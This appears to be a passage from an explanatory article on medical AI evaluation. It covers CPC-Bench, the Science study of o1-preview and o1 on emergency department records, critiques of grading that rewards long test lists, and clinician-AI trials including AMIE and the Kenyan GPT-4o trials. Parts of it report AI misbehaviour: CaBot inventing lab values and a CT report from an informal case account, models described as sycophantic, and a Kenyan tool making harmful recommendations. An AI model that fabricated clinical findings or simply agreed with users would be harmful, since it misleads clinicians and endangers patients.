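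A disagreement rate of 14 percent casts more doubt on o3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro than on its lead over physicians. In the main diagnostic task, o3 scored 84 percent and Gemini 78 percent, and a grader that slightly favoured one model's phrasing could produce a gap of that size. In an earlier study, 20 internists who could search freely online had the right diagnosis in their top ten in 45 percent of 302 CPCs. Even if every disagreement had favoured o3, its score would still be about 70 percent.

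That earlier study provides the human baseline for the main diagnostic task, though its physicians worked on different cases. The first version of the paper gives no physician scores for the other nine tasks, a serious gap by the standard in Manrai's own editorial.

The marking scheme for testing plans has a different flaw. A plan earns full marks if it includes every test the doctors ordered, even if it adds many more. A model that orders almost everything could score very well while exposing a patient to needless cost and risk. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that benchmarks should assess the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. The 98 percent that o3 scored on this task is weak evidence of how safely it worked or how well it used resources.

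### Tidy cases and private questions

Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that CPCs are "highly-curated and information-dense" teaching cases, a limitation the *Science* paper also conceded. They respond by testing more than the final diagnosis. The touchpoints and omission tasks address part of the problem, but both still start from a written account that a doctor has prepared.

*If AI Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors* describes a test of CaBot on a less tidy account. Its writer, a physician, told CaBot about a man with sudden abdominal pain without organising the details as a doctor would. CaBot invented laboratory values, examination findings and a CT report, and diagnosed a twisted stomach when the man had a twisted bowel. When the writer entered a formal summary by the doctors who had treated the man, CaBot appeared to invent nothing. It diagnosed an obstruction in the small intestine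 rather than the large one, a mistake that would barely have changed the next steps.

This was one patient, and the formal summary also contained more information. But it exposed a fault that CPC-Bench is unlikely to detect, because a model is less likely to make up results when the case is complete. Caruso reports that CaBot is not ready for clinical use, and that Manrai and Buckley say it would first need improvement, further validation and protections for patient privacy.

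Buckley has gone further than the 2024 preprint's warning that the cases are becoming saturated. He suggested to Harvard Magazine (*AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*) that o1-preview's performance on them was already close to the best possible.

The researchers keep the full scoring set private and plan to release a smaller public one, with 100 diagnostic cases and 30 Image Challenge questions. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, although the journal has already published the cases themselves. It also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions or checking the grader's decisions. The public set is too small to compare models with similar scores. With 100 cases, a score of 84 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, more than the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Independent physicians could provide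 much of the missing scrutiny by auditing a random sample of the private questions and grades under a confidentiality agreement.

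## What did tests on hard cases and real emergency patients show?

On April 30, 2026, *Science* published a study by Brodeur, Manrai and colleagues, first posted as a preprint in December 2024. They tested o1-preview on five sets of written cases, then gave its successor, o1, the hospital records of 76 emergency patients. The models matched or beat physicians on most tasks, but the size of their lead depended heavily on what the graders gave credit for.

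### Five sets of written cases

| Test | Cases | o1-preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing CPCs | 143 | Listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% | GPT-4 got 72.9% on 70 of the cases, where o1-preview got 88.6% |
| Explaining the reasoning | 20 | Perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 80 |
| Managing patients | 5 | Median 89% | Physicians with conventional resources 34% |
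| Landmark diagnostic cases | 6 | Median 97% | Physicians with conventional resources 74% |
| Estimating probabilities | 5 | Close to GPT-4 | 553 practitioners |

In the CPCs, o1-preview's first suggested diagnosis was correct 52 percent of the time. Two physicians judged that it chose the right next test in 87.5 percent of cases and a helpful one in another 11 percent.

The reasoning test used teaching cases that release information in four stages. Physicians scored each write-up on a ten-point scale for how well it documented the thinking behind a diagnosis. The management cases asked for decisions such as which antibiotic to use or how to approach a conversation about end-of-life care, and they produced the study's most quoted result, 89 percent against 34 percent.

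Two of the comparisons with physicians were inconclusive. Given the triage information from 18 of the teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92 percent of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must rule out. That was not significantly better than the results for GPT-4, attending physicians (doctors who have finished training) or residents. On the six landmark cases, o1-preview scored higher than physicians with conventional resources, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.055).

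The probability test required estimates of how likely a disease was before and after a test result. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, except on stress tests for heart disease, where its estimates were closer to the scientific reference values than those of GPT-4 or the practitioners. Manrai said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that the model "outperformed our very large physician baseline". The largest group in that baseline was the 553 practitioners who took the probability test, where the model's advantage was least clear.

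These mixed results fit poorly with the claim in the preprint's abstract that the model showed "superhuman diagnostic and reasoning abilities" in all experiments. The journal version's title no longer includes "superhuman". According to the medical reference service epocrates, the journal version states instead that LLMs "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". This is still a strong claim, but "most" allows for the exceptions, and the claim is about benchmarks rather than human ability in general.

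### The emergency department experiment

The 76 patients had come to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers chose them at random from people whom the hospital went on to admit to a medical ward or intensive care. They used the text of the records as it stood, without rewriting it into a vignette, and divided it into three stages:

- **Triage:** age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's note.
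- **Emergency physician's evaluation:** the doctors' notes, examination findings, and results of blood tests and scans.
- **Admission:** the inpatient team's own notes and assessment.

At each stage, o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, each grader answered "can't tell" about 84 percent of the time, so the blinding seems to have worked. The researchers used records of past visits, so the models played no part in the patients' care.

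The number of patients for whom each list contained the correct diagnosis, or something very close to it, was as follows:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 | 42 of 76 | 38 of 76 |
| Admission | 62 of 76 | 60 of 76 | 53 of 76 |

For the middle stage, the preprint's slightly larger set of 79 cases gives 55 for o1, against 48 and 40 for the physicians.

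At triage, o1 was nine patients ahead of the better of the two physicians. That lead would be statistically significant in a paired comparison only if o1 and the physician had disagreed on fewer than about 20 patients. Its 13-patient lead over the other physician would be narrowly significant even if o1's successes were unrelated to the physician's. By the time patients were admitted, o1 was only two patients ahead of the physician who did better at triage.

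Rodman, one of Manrai's co-senior authors, sees the result as a check on all the earlier tests. In Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he says the models' diagnostic performance is "not just an artifact of the evaluation mechanisms like vignettes". That answers part of the case against exam-style testing, because a skill that worked only on tidied cases should have largely disappeared with real patients' records. But the records still reflected nurses' and doctors' choices about what to ask, examine and write down. Rodman also told Michigan Public that the model would be unlikely to do as well on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

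The study also extends the critique to the harder cases, because models now score close to the maximum on them. Aldo Faisal, who studies AI at Imperial College London, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that he thinks the field has saturated them. He wants researchers to ask whether a model can help a clinician make a better decision in a real workflow. Brodeur and his colleagues similarly call for prospective trials, which enrol patients or clinicians first and then measure what happens when they use the AI.

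Manrai made the same call when the paper came out. According to Harvard Magazine, he told reporters that the findings do not mean "AI replaces doctors", whatever companies selling medical AI may say. He said the study used only text, while doctors also listen to patients and read X-rays and heart tracings. His team is running parallel studies on images and other signals. He warned that models make mistakes and "can be sycophantic", meaning they tend to agree with the user, but said they were already helping patients and doctors.

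### Objections to the study

Some early headlines said that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, replied in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026) that the study had tested internists, not emergency physicians, who have far more practice at working from a triage note. The internists did nearly as well as the model at admission, the stage they know best. NPR and TechCrunch changed their headlines after the criticism.

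Her objection refutes the headline, but it does not show that emergency physicians would have outperformed the AI. All 76 patients were ill enough to be admitted, so they had conditions that internists regularly treat. Only a new comparison with several emergency physicians would settle that question.

Panthagani's second objection is more serious because it concerns the task itself. An emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether a patient has something that could kill them. A doctor who can list only five diagnoses for chest pain may include a rare, deadly cause and leave out heartburn. If the patient has heartburn, that list counts as a failure in the study, even though it may have been the safer one. Panthagani would rather know how often the model misses deadly conditions.

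Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this in their preprint. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions often concern triage, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. Their closest equivalent to Panthagani's measure is the "cannot-miss" score, on which the model had no significant advantage.

In an online response to the paper, reprinted in their own *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the scoring rewarded long lists. In one management case, the first question offered 19 points across 22 items for investigating weight loss, and no points were deducted for unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient had enough to eat. In a CPC where the diagnosis was Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests,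 including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

Long lists clearly helped o1-preview in the CPCs, where about a third of its successes came from diagnoses below the top of its list, but they cannot account for all of its performance. Its first suggestion alone was right in 52 percent of cases, while internists in an earlier study, which used mostly different CPCs, had the answer in their top ten only 45 percent of the time. In the emergency department experiment, everyone was limited to five diagnoses. On the management cases, GPT-4 scored only 42 percent under the same marking scheme as o1-preview, so being an LLM was not enough to score well, though o1-preview may have written longer answers.

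Scoring that ignores unnecessary tests, as with the testing plans in CPC-Bench, hides their cost. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports on a study of 200 cases in which LLMs recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians.

allenlimd also objects that five of the six experiments compared the model with physicians from earlier publications. The complaint that these physicians saw different cases is wrong for the management, landmark and teaching cases, where the researchers reused the originals. But different graders marked the model's answers, and they may have been more generous. On the management cases, the model's median rests on just five answers. This makes the exact 55-point gap unreliable, although a difference in grading would have to be very large to explain all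 of it. The emergency department experiment avoids the problem, since the same graders marked the model and the physicians.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the study does not analyse whether the model's errors are concentrated among older patients, people who do not speak English or those with unusual symptoms. The model had 25 misses at triage, all at a single hospital, so such an analysis could have detected only very large differences.

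*Science* published the study with an invited Perspective by Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University. They write that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor", and that matching physicians on authentic clinical tasks is much harder. In Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), they argue that improved patient outcomes must be the measure of success, rather than exam scores, benchmarks or demonstrations. This argument applies to CPCs as much as to licensing questions, and it supports the trials the study's authors want more than it counts against the study.

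### Why a good solo score may not help a doctor

Doctors would mostly use these systems as a second opinion, so the systems' value depends on how well the two work together. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial with 50 physicians, most of them internists. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Each had an hour to work through up to six of the unreleased landmark cases. Graders gave credit for the final answer, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and sensible next steps.

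Physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 92. The estimated benefit was 2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. All 22 surviving transcripts from the GPT-4 group showed that the physicians had used the model.

A simple model helps to explain how a good adviser can add so little. Suppose a doctor alone gets a share d of cases right, the AI gets a share m right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Let a be the chance that the doctor accepts a correct answer from the AI after getting the case wrong, and h the chance that a wrong answer from the AI talks the doctor out of a right one. Together they get this share right:

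d + (1 − d)ma − d(1 − m)h

If a doctor alone is right 74 percent of the time and the AI alone is right 92 percent of the time, a doctor who always knew when to listen to the AI would be right about 98 percent of the time. The doctor would score 76 percent if they accepted only 8 percent of the AI's useful corrections and were never misled, or if they accepted 21 percent and were misled half the time the AI was wrong. These figures are only an illustration, because the trial's scores are not shares of cases answered correctly. A benchmark measures the AI's accuracy, but the benefit to a doctor also depends on how often the doctor accepts useful corrections and how often the AI's errors mislead them.

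Prompting may be part of the reason, because the researchers refined the instructions used when GPT-4 worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own. Doctors may also have held on to their first impression or dismissed good suggestions, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

The result also depends on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a second randomised trial, gave 92 physicians the five management cases that Brodeur and his co-authors later reused. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95 percent interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same on these cases as GPT-4 alone, with medians of 41 and 42 percent. Xing suggests the physicians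 may have deferred to the model, though similar medians do not establish that.

The gap can be much wider when the user is not a doctor. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a study by Bean and colleagues in which LLMs identified the right condition 95 percent of the time from complete descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83 percent when patients wrote the descriptions and to 64 percent when the information came out over a conversation. Members of the public who used the models and decided for themselves were right only 34 percent of the time, no better than people without an LLM. A better benchmark could reproduce the first two drops, but measuring the third requires observing what people do with the advice.

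### Studies in live care

Two of Manrai's co-authors on the *Science* paper, Peter Brodeur and Adam Rodman, also ran a study with Google at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their problem to AMIE, a Google system built on its Gemini 2.5 models, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient was distressed or at risk. No conversation needed to be stopped, but the physicians stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, including once when AMIE placed a past operation in the future.

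AMIE had listed the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and had put it first for 55. Graders who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective, which fits the complaint about long lists of tests.

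The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether AMIE improved care. The clinicians received AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the visit, so their diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE's. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study is good evidence that such a system can interview carefully selected patients under supervision, but weaker evidence about how it would perform without supervision.

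A much larger trial in Kenya measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half had GPT-4o built into their electronic records, where it checked their notes and flagged possible problems in green, yellow or red. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses.

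Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Reviewers found better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the records of officers who had the AI. The AI cost about four cents per patient, less than the estimated saving on antibiotics.

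An expert panel reviewed 1,000 trial cases in which the system had raised a red alert and judged its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716. Much of the system's potential benefit may have been lost because officers often did not fully follow its advice.

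Following an AI tool's advice more often would not always make care safer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used such a tool in 2024. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, which may overlap with those 115, the tool's advice led clinicians to remove a risk from their first draft.
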